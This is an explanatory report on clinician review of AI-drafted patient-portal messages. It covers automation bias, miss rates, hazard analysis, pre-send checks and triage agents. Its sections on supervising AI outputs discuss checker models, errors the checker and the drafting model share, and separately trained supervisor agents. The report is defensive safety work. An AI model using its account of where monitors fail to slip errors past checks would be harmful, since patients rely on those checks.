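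PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the four erroneous drafts. Between 13 and 15 physicians missed each error, and 35–45% sent the erroneous drafts unedited. Only one physician corrected all four. In a survey afterwards, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

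The ketoacidosis draft was the hardest to catch, and 15 physicians missed it. It gave generic advice about stomach viruses, and a reader who checked each sentence might have found nothing false. Physicians had to return to the parent's message and make the diagnosis themselves to see the problem.

The simulation was small, so if 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. The four errors also differ much in importance, since a pharmacist would probably question a misspelt drug name, but perhaps nobody would question advice to wait out a stomach bug. Every physician worked from AI drafts, so the simulation can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written their own replies.

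An earlier study, *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), estimated how often drafts are dangerous before editing. Six radiation oncologists at a Mass General Brigham hospital in Boston assessed GPT-4's replies to 100 invented cancer patients. In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), the physician thought the draft posed a risk of severe harm if sent unedited, and in one a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was. Some drafts had two assessors, so 7.1% is only roughly the share of drafts. The study dates from 2023, and current models should make fewer such mistakes.

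### A rough estimate of the harm that gets through

The rate of harmful messages that reach patients is the share of drafts that are harmful, *h*, multiplied by the share of those that reviewers miss, *m*. With the Boston figure for *h* and the simulation's figure for *m*:

0.071 × 0.666 ≈ 0.047, or about 47 harmful messages per 1,000 drafts

This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the two numbers come from different patients, doctors and kinds of error. It also assumes that clinicians use every draft. If they used only one in five, and chose without regard to quality, about nine harmful messages would reach patients per 1,000 replies. Clinicians probably discard the worst drafts more often, which would lower the number further.

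The formula is more useful for showing what happens as models improve. In the example, reviewers catch about 24 harmful drafts per 1,000, or one in every 42 they read. Suppose a better model produces a tenth as many harmful drafts. Even if reviewers missed all of them, only about seven per 1,000 would reach patients, far fewer than before. If reviewers still caught a third, they would have to read about 420 drafts to catch one. Patients would be safer, but clinicians would have less reason to expect the next draft to be wrong.

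A patient may not catch the error either. She knows her own symptoms but usually trusts a message from her doctor, and she may not be told that AI wrote it, because some laws don't require disclosure if a clinician has reviewed the message.

### Why reviewers miss errors

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias can cause. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the software didn't prompt her to. Sending outdated vaccination advice is an error of commission. Sending the stomach-bug reply is mostly an error of omission, since the draft didn't mention that the child needed emergency care.

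Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%. Errors were much more common than they would be in a good product, so these percentages don't carry over to ordinary practice. Still, ten correct suggestions were enough to win specialists' trust, and a clinician using a portal tool may see hundreds of acceptable drafts before a dangerous one.

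A related problem is *anchoring*, in which seeing an answer first shifts a person's judgement towards it. The Boston oncologists first answered patients without help and later edited GPT-4's drafts. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The edited replies also resembled the drafts in content. Compared with the physicians' own replies, the drafts gave more education and self-care advice but less often told the patient to come in. Agreement between physicians on clinical content, measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.10 to 0.52 when they edited drafts.

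More agreement between doctors is an improvement when the draft is right, but two doctors who approve the same draft after reading it have not given independent opinions. A service that asked a second doctor to check the first one's approval would gain less protection than it expected, unless the second doctor wrote down her own view before seeing the draft.

Anchoring is also hard to detect in any single reply, because good doctors answer the same message differently. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) found that using one clinician's reply as a draft for another would save the second only about 24% of the edits. With that much variation, a reply that follows a mistaken draft can easily look like the doctor's own preference.

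Some evidence points the other way. In the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had its help from those of physicians who did not, and found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. A likely reason is that these physicians then saw the patients and could form their own view. A doctor reviewing a portal draft has only the patient's message and the record, which she might not open.

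Time pressure makes a clinician less likely to review a draft carefully. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) cites figures of up to 20 messages and 50 minutes a day in the inbox, with 37% of that time outside working hours. That leaves two and a half minutes per message to read the question, check the record and write the reply. A good draft shortens the writing, and review improves if the clinician spends the saved time checking. If she uses it to finish work earlier, the draft has also replaced some of the thinking she would have done while writing.

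### Use, editing and time in practice

The Stanford study followed 162 clinicians for five weeks. They used the available drafts 20% of the time on average, and the time they took to reply didn't change significantly. But their scores fell from 61 to 47 out of 100 for mental workload and from 1.95 to 1.62 out of 4 for work exhaustion. Fewer than half of the clinicians completed both surveys, and there was no control group. Mental workload may have fallen because starting from a draft was easier than writing from scratch, but it may also have fallen because clinicians stopped checking carefully.

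Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues studied 100 physicians at a hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, over 16 weeks in 2024. The physicians started from the AI-generated draft in 58% of 919 replies, but in more than half of those they replaced nearly all of it. In 227 replies, a quarter of the total, at least 10% of the words matched the draft. One patient asked when to send in a stool sample after a norovirus infection. The draft advised waiting until the virus had cleared, up to three weeks after the symptoms. The physician advised waiting four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high.

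Seegmiller and colleagues at Dartmouth collected 146,000 exchanges in which human clinicians had answered patients between 2020 and 2024, and used about 144,000 of them to train models. They then compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies in much smaller test sets. A separate language model estimated how much a clinician would have to add and delete to turn each draft into the clinician's reply. It estimated that drafts from the best models would need 25–26% fewer edits than writing from scratch. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes this as a study of a portal that uses AI to draft replies, but according to the paper, the hospital had not used the models for live messages, and the researchers did not measure how long clinicians took.

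| Study | Harm | Use of drafts | Editing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, simulation | Physicians missed two thirds of erroneous drafts | All replies began with a draft | 35–45% sent erroneous drafts unedited | No figure |
| Chen, Guevara and colleagues, Boston | Risk of severe harm in 7.1% of assessments | All replies in the second stage began with a draft | Content stayed close to the draft | Physicians felt more efficient in 77% of cases |
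| Garcia and colleagues, Stanford | Not measured | 20%, averaged over clinicians | No figure | No significant change |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, Groningen | Not measured | 58% of replies | 25% of replies kept a meaningful part of the draft | 153 seconds with such a draft, 157 from a blank page |
| Seegmiller and colleagues, Dartmouth | Not measured | No live use | Estimated 25–26% fewer edits | Not measured |

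The two hospitals' figures for use were calculated differently. Stanford's 20% is an average that gives every clinician equal weight, however many messages each one answered. Groningen's figure counts every reply equally, and by that measure Stanford's clinicians used about 14% of the available drafts. The Groningen physicians had also chosen to take an online course to get the tool, so they were probably more interested in it than the average doctor.

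AI drafts saved little time because they take time to read. In Groningen, physicians who kept a meaningful part of the draft spent a median of 53 seconds before starting their reply, compared with 34 seconds when they started from a blank reply. They then wrote for 74 seconds instead of 88. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians in San Diego, likewise found that physicians spent longer reading and wrote longer replies, with no change in reply time. Researchers at NYU found that drafts saved about 20 seconds, or 7%, per reply, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, but warned that reviewing and editing could cancel the saving.

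Clinicians also choose when to use a draft. If they use drafts mainly for simple questions, those replies will be quick whether or not the draft helped. This may explain the mixed results of a study summarised in Overton (2026), *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*. The study linked AI drafts to faster replies, but it linked adopting the tool to longer turnaround. Clinicians also did no less work after hours.

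The quality of a draft depends heavily on the records the model can search. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing who or what had written each one. They judged that about 28% of the drafts from Epic's built-in tool needed no editing, compared with about 70% for two systems that could search the hospital's full records and its radiotherapy database. The systems also used different models, so record access may not explain the whole gap. The clinicians agreed only weakly on which drafts were correct, so a draft that seems to need no editing still needs checking.

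This 70% is compatible with Dartmouth's 26% because Cao and colleagues asked whether a draft was good enough to send, while Seegmiller and colleagues asked how closely it matched what one clinician had written. By that second measure, a good draft that differed from the clinician's reply counted as needing edits.

In the comparison, smaller models without special training gathered less information than clinicians did, a weakness that matters for treatment. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medicines in 30%, while the models' replies included these questions in 2% and 5% of cases. Yet 82% of the models' replies offered a treatment plan, compared with 19% of the clinicians' replies. Dartmouth gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI reply suggested that the drug might require some changes to her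 diet, while a physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer who only corrects what is in the draft would not add that question.

None of the deployment studies measured harm. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues conclude that using the drafts was safe, but they compared wording and times and did not check the sent replies for errors. Low use and heavy editing are reassuring because they show that physicians were not approving everything automatically, but they don't measure how many of the drafts physicians kept were dangerous.

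### Asynchronous oversight of a chatbot

A physician reviews the entire consultation with g-AMIE, the Google chatbot that is not allowed to give individual advice. Google's researchers call this *asynchronous oversight* because the physician decides after the interview and doesn't have to watch it.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* describes a system in which a chatbot asks broad questions about the patient's history, narrows down the possible diagnoses with further questions, and summarises the conversation for the patient to correct. A second AI agent checks every reply for individual advice before the patient sees it and can rewrite the reply up to three times. A third agent writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, then drafts a message to the patient. The physician sees the full conversation next to the note and the message, can edit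 both, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

In the study, actors played patients in 60 scenarios, going through each once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians also had to withhold advice and write a note and message for review. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the cases without knowing who had conducted the interview, and independent physicians rated the results.

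g-AMIE covered 64% of the warning symptoms on the scenarios' checklists, against 52% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 40% for the physicians. Its first diagnosis was correct in 82% of cases, against 63% and 53%. The independent raters judged the overall quality favourably, after review, in 68% of g-AMIE's cases, 43% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants', and 35% of the physicians'. Reviewing a case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

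The reviewers contributed less than one might expect. They accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios, but the independent raters thought the reviewer had failed to edit the message appropriately in 43.3%. Edits to g-AMIE's notes did not improve the diagnosis in 93.3% of scenarios, and made it worse in 21.7%. A high acceptance rate therefore shows that reviewers were satisfied but is weak evidence that the messages were right. The same caution applies to the agreement rates in Utah's prescription pilots.

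Harmful edits also change the earlier calculation. If a reviewer turns a share *e* of good drafts into harmful ones, the rate of harmful messages becomes:

*h* × *m* + (1 − *h*) × *e*

In the earlier example, 0.71% of the better model's drafts are harmful and reviewers catch a third of them. Review then reduces harm only if reviewers make fewer than about one in 420 good drafts harmful. Nobody has measured this rate, *e*, for treatment messages, and a less accurate diagnosis in a note doesn't always harm a patient. But as drafts improve, reviewers' own mistakes become a larger part of the remaining risk.

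The study has several limitations. The patients were actors who communicated by text. The human clinicians had no practice at taking a history while withholding advice, so the comparison probably understates their ability. The reviewers also had no special training, and some wanted to contact the patient directly, which the software didn't allow. The independent raters may sometimes have disagreed with a reviewer's priorities even though the reviewer had made no mistake. The 40% time saving comes from comparing separate studies. All the researchers were Google employees.

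For treatment follow-up, the most useful part of this design may be the interview. If a chatbot had asked Joan how many tablets she was taking and shown her answer next to the proposed second drug, her doctor would have had the fact missing from the record. Without that answer, even a careful reviewer would probably have approved the wrong recommendation.

### Ways to make review more reliable

One proposal is to highlight the drafts, or parts of drafts, that are most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases. Its registration, listed by DecenTrialz (2026), describes a warning that gives the model's general accuracy and uses a colour to show its confidence in each case. Six diagnostic cases are a reasonable test of whether such colours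 affect a doctor's judgement, but not of whether she would still notice them after months of portal messages. The colours also have to be accurate, because marking the stomach-bug reply green for high confidence could make the error even harder to catch.

Links from each statement to its source in the record have a better rationale. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. It also reports that explanations of the AI's reasoning don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. A link instead takes the doctor to evidence that the AI didn't write. In the g-AMIE study, reviewers had the full conversation beside the note and consistently corrected details that the chatbot had made up, but they weren't compared with reviewers who lacked the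 conversation. Links also do little to reveal omissions, because a question missing from the draft has no source to link to.

Services could insert test drafts with known errors, as Biro and colleagues did in their simulation, and block them from reaching patients. This would measure each service's miss rate, which acceptance rates can't do. A service would need about 90 test drafts to estimate a miss rate near two thirds to within ten percentage points. Some drafts should contain omissions, because a test containing only misspelt drug names would make review look better than it is. Test drafts might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but the simulation didn't test whether practice helped.

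Protected time for review addresses the pressure directly, but the g-AMIE results suggest that it isn't enough by itself. Reviewers in that study spent about 60% as long on a case as a full text consultation would take, and raters still found many of their edits inadequate. It would also help to focus clinicians' time on work where their judgement matters. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study in which edits about clinical interpretation took the most time per message, while scheduling edits took the most time in total because they were so frequent. If office staff handled the scheduling questions, doctors would have more time for the clinical ones without working longer.

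A separate AI model can also check each draft. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, built such a checker at Stanford and compared it with a physician's review of 100 drafts. The physician found errors in 57, a high share partly because the researchers had chosen many drafts that the checker had flagged. Using only the draft and some information from the record, the checker found 58% of the errors by broad type, such as faulty clinical reasoning or poor communication. With up to five past replies to similar messages added, it found 64%, but about four in ten of its flags were still wrong. The past replies also reflect what local doctors usually say, so the checker may miss mistakes that those doctors often make.

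In the earlier example, a checker that caught 64% of the harmful drafts that reviewers missed would cut the number reaching patients from 47 to about 17 per 1,000. This assumes that the clinician corrects every error the checker finds, and that the checker detects errors that fool a doctor as easily as it detects others. The second assumption is doubtful, because the doctor and the checker may both accept a fluent, plausible reply that leaves out an urgent question. The checker could also create a new form of automation bias. In a larger set of 1,570 drafts, it flagged about a fifth, and a busy clinician might stop reading the rest carefully. A service could test for this by including deliberate errors among the drafts that the checker passes.

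## Safety requirements for messages sent without a clinician

A clinician reviewing a message to Joan might notice that it is about another patient, or that her last blood test is a year old. Without a reviewer, the software has to catch such problems or hold the message back. A service can set its safety requirements by listing the ways a message could hurt someone and choosing a safeguard against each.

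### Hazard analysis

Engineers call this exercise a *hazard analysis*. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, manufacturers estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, reduce the risk, and assess the risk that remains. The best safeguard is a design that makes the harm impossible, and a warning to the user is the last resort. A maximum dose that the software can't exceed is therefore better than a warning telling Marcus to question any dose that looks high.

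| Failure | Possible cause | Harm | Safeguard | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | Marcus's old phone number now belongs to someone else | A stranger reads his insulin dose, or follows it | Show the dose only after a login | Give two test patients the same name or number |
| Stale data | A meter uploads last month's readings | The dose rises although his blood sugar has since fallen | Check the measurement date, not the upload date | Upload old readings today and expect no message |
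| Wrong dose | The pharmacy changes Joan's tablets from 5 mg to 10 mg, and the message tells her to take two | She takes 20 mg instead of 10 mg | Set a maximum dose and confirm the tablet strength | Try every dose with every tablet strength |
| Missed emergency | A patient mentions chest pain in a message about refills | Treatment comes too late | Search for warning signs before doing anything else | Hide the same symptom among reassuring details |
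| Misunderstood wording | A Spanish speaker reads "once" as the Spanish word for eleven | An overdose | Use tested wording in the patient's language | Ask patients what they would take tonight |
| Undelivered message | Joan has turned off notifications | She stays on 5 mg while her record shows 10 mg | Change the recorded dose only after she confirms it | Block delivery and check that staff find out |
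| Contradictory instructions | A cardiologist stopped the drug yesterday | She takes both drugs, or neither | Compare the message with all current orders | Add a conflicting order just before sending |

A better language model would remove few of these causes, because most involve phone numbers, upload times and orders from other clinics. In several of the tests, the correct result is to send no message. A service that measures only the quality of the messages it sends would not detect that the software had stopped withholding bad ones.

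### Ten checks before and after sending

The software runs the safeguards as a series of checks in a fixed order. Some are legally required, and others are just good engineering practice. The official requirements in the table come from ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), the call for proposals for its heart disease agents. They apply only to teams that the agency funds. HIPAA is the main US law on the privacy and security of health data.

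| Check | What stops Joan's message or triggers follow-up | Basis in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The record and the login belong to different people | Legal duty (HIPAA) |
| Permitted task | The software has no authorisation to change blood pressure drugs | Legal duty (medical device law) |
| Sufficient current data | Her readings are too few or too old | Engineering practice |
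| Approved action | Her doctor has not allowed 10 mg | Legal duty (state prescribing law) |
| Agreement with the order | The message gives 10 mg and the pharmacy order 5 mg | Engineering practice |
| Wording and language | She reads Spanish and the text is in English | Legal duty for language, engineering practice for reading level |
| Emergency instructions | The text doesn't tell her when to seek urgent help | Engineering practice; ARPA-H requires a procedure for urgent cases |
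| Delivery and confirmation | She hasn't confirmed the new dose | Engineering practice |
| Log | The software can't save a record of its decision | Legal duty for system activity (HIPAA); ARPA-H requires a full log |
| Stop | A person or a monitoring system has halted the service | ARPA-H requirement, otherwise engineering practice |

Confirming the patient's identity comes first because every later check uses the patient's record and would be useless on the wrong one. Which tasks the software may perform depends on the law as well as on what it can do. ARPA-H treats changing a prescription for high blood pressure as a medical device function that needs FDA authorisation, but it does not treat nutrition support or help with finding care that way. In Utah, agreements with the state limit which prescriptions the AI systems of Doctronic and Legion may renew.

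The amount of data needed depends on the drug. *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026) describes heart failure treatment as four classes of drug whose doses doctors increase over months, checking kidney function, other blood tests and blood pressure at each step. Six days of home readings may be enough for Joan's amlodipine, but they can't show whether a heart failure drug has raised a patient's potassium to a dangerous level.

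Ordinary code can check the message against the order by extracting the drug, dose, frequency and start date from the finished text and comparing them with what the pharmacy will receive. This check should run immediately before the message is sent, since a message that waits overnight may be out of date by morning. If the pharmacy rejects the order, the message shouldn't be sent.

Readability is harder to check automatically. Ye and colleagues point out that formulas for estimating a text's school grade can disagree by several grades on the same passage. These formulas also mostly measure surface features such as word length. "Stop the new tablet and go back to the old one" would score very well, but a patient with three new tablets wouldn't know what to do. A better test is to ask a few patients what they would take tonight after reading the message.

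Health providers that receive US federal funds must also give patients with limited English meaningful access to their care. A 2024 rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation when accuracy is essential. A service can have a standard text translated once, but a translator would need to review newly generated Spanish dose instructions every time. Some laws also require a disclosure in the message that AI wrote it.

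Joan may not read a message delivered to her phone, or may read it and not follow it. To check, the software could ask her a few days later how many tablets she took that morning.

The log should contain the data behind the decision, the versions of the software and rules, the result of each check, the exact text and Joan's reply. With these records, a service can find every patient affected by a faulty rule or sensor and share what went wrong. ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, has opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

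Stopping the system can cause harm, because Marcus keeps injecting insulin after the software stops. ARPA-H wants a "safe mode" to follow a hard stop. For a titration service, a sensible safe mode would block new dose changes, keep emergency information available, tell patients whom to call and pass open cases to staff. The service should rehearse the stop and the switch to safe mode while messages are queued, and count how many still reach patients after the stop.

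### Templates and generated wording

The most predictable message is a fixed template. A clinician writes the text once, and the software fills in the drug, the dose and the date. With ten drugs, four possible actions and three languages, a service has 120 texts, and a pharmacist and translators can read all of them before any patient does. But a template can't help a patient who replies that she is travelling and has only four tablets left.

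A language model that writes the whole message, including the dose, can respond to almost anything. Nobody can read all its possible messages in advance, so the service has to test a sample. If clinicians check 1,000 messages and find no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (3 divided by 1,000, a common approximation for the upper 95% confidence limit). At that rate, a service sending 10,000 messages a month would send about 30 dangerous ones. Each new version of the model would also need fresh tests.

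A compromise between a template and a fully generated message is for the software to insert an instruction that the model can't alter, and for the model to write an explanation around it. The dose is then as reliable as in a template. The main new risk is that the explanation contradicts the instruction. For example, the instruction might tell the patient to take 10 mg from tomorrow, while the explanation says that nothing needs to change before the next appointment. Code that compares doses would miss this, because the explanation doesn't mention a dose. The service should therefore forbid the model from telling patients what to do or when, and limit it to explanation.

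Two companies in ADVOCATE separate conversation from treatment decisions in this way. In Atman Health's system, which Hodson describes from the company's announcement, a language model reads the records and talks to the patient. A separate rules engine makes the decisions, using more than 9,000 clinical criteria and 6,900 titration profiles, and records the logic, evidence and ISO 14971 hazard class of each recommendation. According to ARPA-H, UpDoc's system checks every proposed action against approved protocols before carrying it out.

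This is a good design for treatment messages, but the rules engine can still go wrong if the language model passes it a false dose, such as the one in Joan's record.

### A second model as a checker

A second model can check each message before it goes out and block any that look wrong. This is most useful for problems that simple code can't detect, such as a reassuring sentence that contradicts the instruction, or a symptom in the patient's last message that the reply doesn't address.

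How much it helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Let *e* be the share of messages with a dangerous error and *s* the share of those errors that fool both models. The checker misses a fraction *m* of the rest. The share of all messages that are dangerous and still go out is:

*e* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*]

Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages contain a dangerous error and the checker misses 10% of the errors it can recognise. If the models share no errors, 10 dangerous messages get through. If they share 30% of the errors, 37 get through. Even a checker that caught every other error would let 30 through, so beyond a certain point it makes more sense to reduce the shared errors than to improve the checker.

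Shared errors can come from similar training or from the same faulty record. Two models from different companies would both accept the false 10 mg dose in Joan's record. ARPA-H requires separate development and training for its patient-facing and supervising agents, partly to discourage the supervisor from agreeing too readily. But both must build on existing foundation models, and both use records from the same health systems, so they may still share some errors. Ye and colleagues also list biases in models that judge other models' work, including a preference for longer answers, sensitivity to the order of answers, and a tendency to favour their own output.

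A different source of information therefore adds more than a third model would. Joan can count her tablets, and Marcus can check a suspicious sensor reading with a finger-prick meter. If the checking model fails to respond, the system should hold the message, because otherwise it would send the message unchecked, possibly on a day when checking is most needed.

### A chatbot that missed emergencies

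OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the general public, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases. They presented each case in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms.

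Four of the cases were clear emergencies, two describing an asthma attack and two diabetic ketoacidosis. In 33 of 64 responses (52%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. Of these errors, 28 were in asthma cases. One explanation identified raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. ChatGPT Health made no such mistake in 128 responses about better-known emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis.

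The 52% is a poor estimate of the danger in ordinary use, because it comes from only four cases and an artificial test in which the chatbot had to choose one of four letters and couldn't ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the basic version of the same four cases to six other models. The models' answers counted as too relaxed 17% of the time in the original format and 50% of the time in free text. But all of the free-text answers counted as too relaxed recommended same-day care, which the scoring treated as the 24-to-48-hour option.

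The format objection applies less to a second failure. ChatGPT Health has a banner that directs people in crisis to a suicide helpline. In the case of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history. It appeared in none when Ramaswamy and colleagues added normal blood test results, even though such results don't make a suicidal patient safer. A service should test its safeguards by adding irrelevant good news to a dangerous case and checking that they still work.

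Later models still underestimate some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 8% of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also found that 60% of the free-text answers made urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. This works in a conversation, where the patient can reply, but a one-way treatment message such as "go to hospital if your oxygen is low" leaves the decision to someone who may not own an oximeter. The software should ask the patient first and hold the treatment change until they answer.

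### When to hand a case to a clinician

Some symptoms and readings should lead to escalation whatever the language model concludes. For Marcus, these *red flags* would include fainting, confusion and blood sugar below 54 mg/dL. The system should check the list of red flags before running the model, and the model should not be able to overrule the result, because it can wrongly dismiss a warning sign. If the danger is immediate, the patient should get a fixed instruction to call emergency services at the same time as the clinician gets the case. The list will miss symptoms that its writers left out or that patients describe in unexpected words, so the model should be able to add escalations.

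Uncertainty is a less reliable trigger for escalation, especially if the service relies on the model's own confidence rating. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of 1,665 responses, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency, so escalating the less confident answers would have caught none of those 23. A service could instead run the model several times and escalate when the answers differ. This finds borderline cases but misses consistent errors, such as when ChatGPT Health left out the crisis banner 16 times out of 16.

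The service should always escalate when a patient asks to speak to a person, without requiring a reason or having the chatbot try to resolve the problem first, because patients know things the software hasn't asked about. It should also escalate if a patient is silent after an instruction has expired, but it should first check whether the message arrived. An unread message may need only a phone call, while a patient who read a new insulin dose, confirmed it and then stopped sending readings may be in trouble.

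For everything else, a service can compare the expected cost of sending a message with the cost of review. Let *p* be the probability that the message causes harm, *H* the cost of that harm and *R* the cost of having a clinician review the case. Sending the message costs *p* × *H* on average. Escalating costs *R*, if the clinician always prevents the harm. Escalation is therefore cheaper when:

*p* × *H* > *R*, or *p* > *R* / *H*

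Suppose ten minutes of a nurse's time costs $10. If a severe episode of low blood sugar costs $5,000, counting Marcus's suffering as well as the hospital bill, the nurse should review any message with more than a 0.2% chance of causing one. If swollen ankles cost $50, the threshold for Joan's amlodipine is 20%. Using one threshold for all drugs would either send the nurse too many amlodipine messages or let dangerous insulin messages go out without review.

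The formula assumes that clinicians catch every harmful message they see. If they catch only a share *c*, the escalation threshold becomes *R* / (*c* × *H*). If they catch a third, as in the Baltimore–Washington simulation of portal messages, the threshold rises from 0.2% to 0.6%. Poor review makes fewer cases worth escalating, but it doesn't make the messages that aren't escalated safe to send. For those, the service may have to withhold the recommendation or restrict the task.

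Such a small *p* is also difficult to estimate. A service would need about 1,500 comparable insulin messages with no severe episodes to be reasonably confident that the risk was below 0.2%. Until it has that evidence, the service should set the threshold as if the risk were higher.

### An autonomous triage agent for remote monitoring

The study by Kim and colleagues, which showed how personal baselines can hide dangerous readings, also gives realistic numbers for the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. Their agent, Sentinel, uses Claude Opus 4.6 to look up a patient's drugs, diagnoses, past readings and notes. It then classifies each new home reading as an emergency (contact within 60 minutes), urgent (within 24 hours), something to monitor (within 14 days) or not an issue.

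The test used 500 past readings of blood pressure, oxygen and weight from 340 patients, who were 70 years old on average and had a median of 19 recorded conditions. Three of six clinicians rated each reading, and their majority vote served as the reference standard. The analysis left out 33 readings to which all three clinicians gave different ratings.

Sentinel identified 23 of the 24 emergencies, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 79%. It did much worse on urgent readings, categorizing 45 of 80 correctly. It rated 22.5% of all readings as more serious than the clinicians did (*over-triage*) and 8.1% as less serious. It correctly identified 85.7% of the readings that needed no prompt action.

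The clinicians' votes were an uncertain standard. They spent a median of 7 to 28 seconds on each reading, and one classed 0.8% of readings as emergencies while another classed 16% that way. If a reading counts as needing prompt action whenever any of the three clinicians thought so, Sentinel's sensitivity for such readings falls from 88.5% to 80%.

Kim and colleagues also asked two physicians to reassess the 17 most extreme cases of over-triage. After discussion, the physicians agreed fully with Sentinel in 11 cases and thought the original vote was too low in the other six. But they had read Sentinel's reasoning before deciding, which could have anchored their judgement. Nobody reassessed the other 88 over-triaged readings in the same way. The result supports the idea that some apparent false alarms were real problems, but it doesn't show how many.

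### Staff capacity at night and at weekends

Suppose a service receives 1,000 readings a day from similar patients, and each alert takes a clinician ten minutes. The study's results give these rounded figures for Sentinel and for the fixed thresholds that Kim and colleagues compared it with:

| Per day | Sentinel | Fixed thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Readings needing prompt action that it finds | 197 | 218 |
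| Readings needing prompt action that it misses | 26 | 4 |
| False alarms | 111 | 317 |
| All alerts | 308 | 535 |
| Clinician hours | 51 | 89 |

If each clinician spends six hours a day on alerts, Sentinel needs nine clinicians and the fixed thresholds need fifteen. The fixed thresholds find about 21 more readings that need action, but they also produce 227 more alerts. That is roughly 11 more alerts, or $106 of nursing time, for each additional reading found. By the cost rule this seems worthwhile, since a missed urgent reading could easily cost more than that.

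But the rule assumes that the service can buy more nursing time. If it has only nine clinicians, the extra alerts delay other patients, and *R* should include the harm from that delay. The thresholds also put every alert in the same urgent category, so staff would have to find about 51 emergencies a day among 535 alerts without knowing which to open first.

A larger share of Sentinel's alerts would be false if the patients were healthier. In the study, 22% of readings needed prompt action. If only 2% did, and Sentinel's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would produce about 158 alerts per 1,000 readings, and 140 of them would be false. Clinicians who find nothing wrong eight times out of nine may start dismissing alerts without reading them.

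Daily averages also don't show peak demand. Sentinel would label about 120 readings a day as emergencies, and patients often measure their blood pressure in the evening. Suppose 20 emergency alerts arrive at even intervals between 7 and 9 pm, when one clinician is on duty. Ten alerts arrive each hour but she can handle only six, so the last patient waits 76 minutes, longer than the 60-minute limit. If two clinicians were on duty, no patient would have to wait.

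A service staffed from nine to five on weekdays covers 40 of the 168 hours in a week. An urgent alert at 6 pm on Friday would wait 63 hours, until 9 am on Monday, although the patient should hear from someone within 24 hours. A case sent to an empty office has not been escalated, so the software must check who is on duty before it counts the case as handed over.

The service can pay for clinician cover, arrange for another provider to take its urgent cases, or limit what the software does when no clinician is available. For example, it could delay Marcus's next insulin increase from Friday evening to Monday morning. It can't safely delay a dose reduction after low blood sugar, so a service that manages insulin needs some clinician cover at all times.

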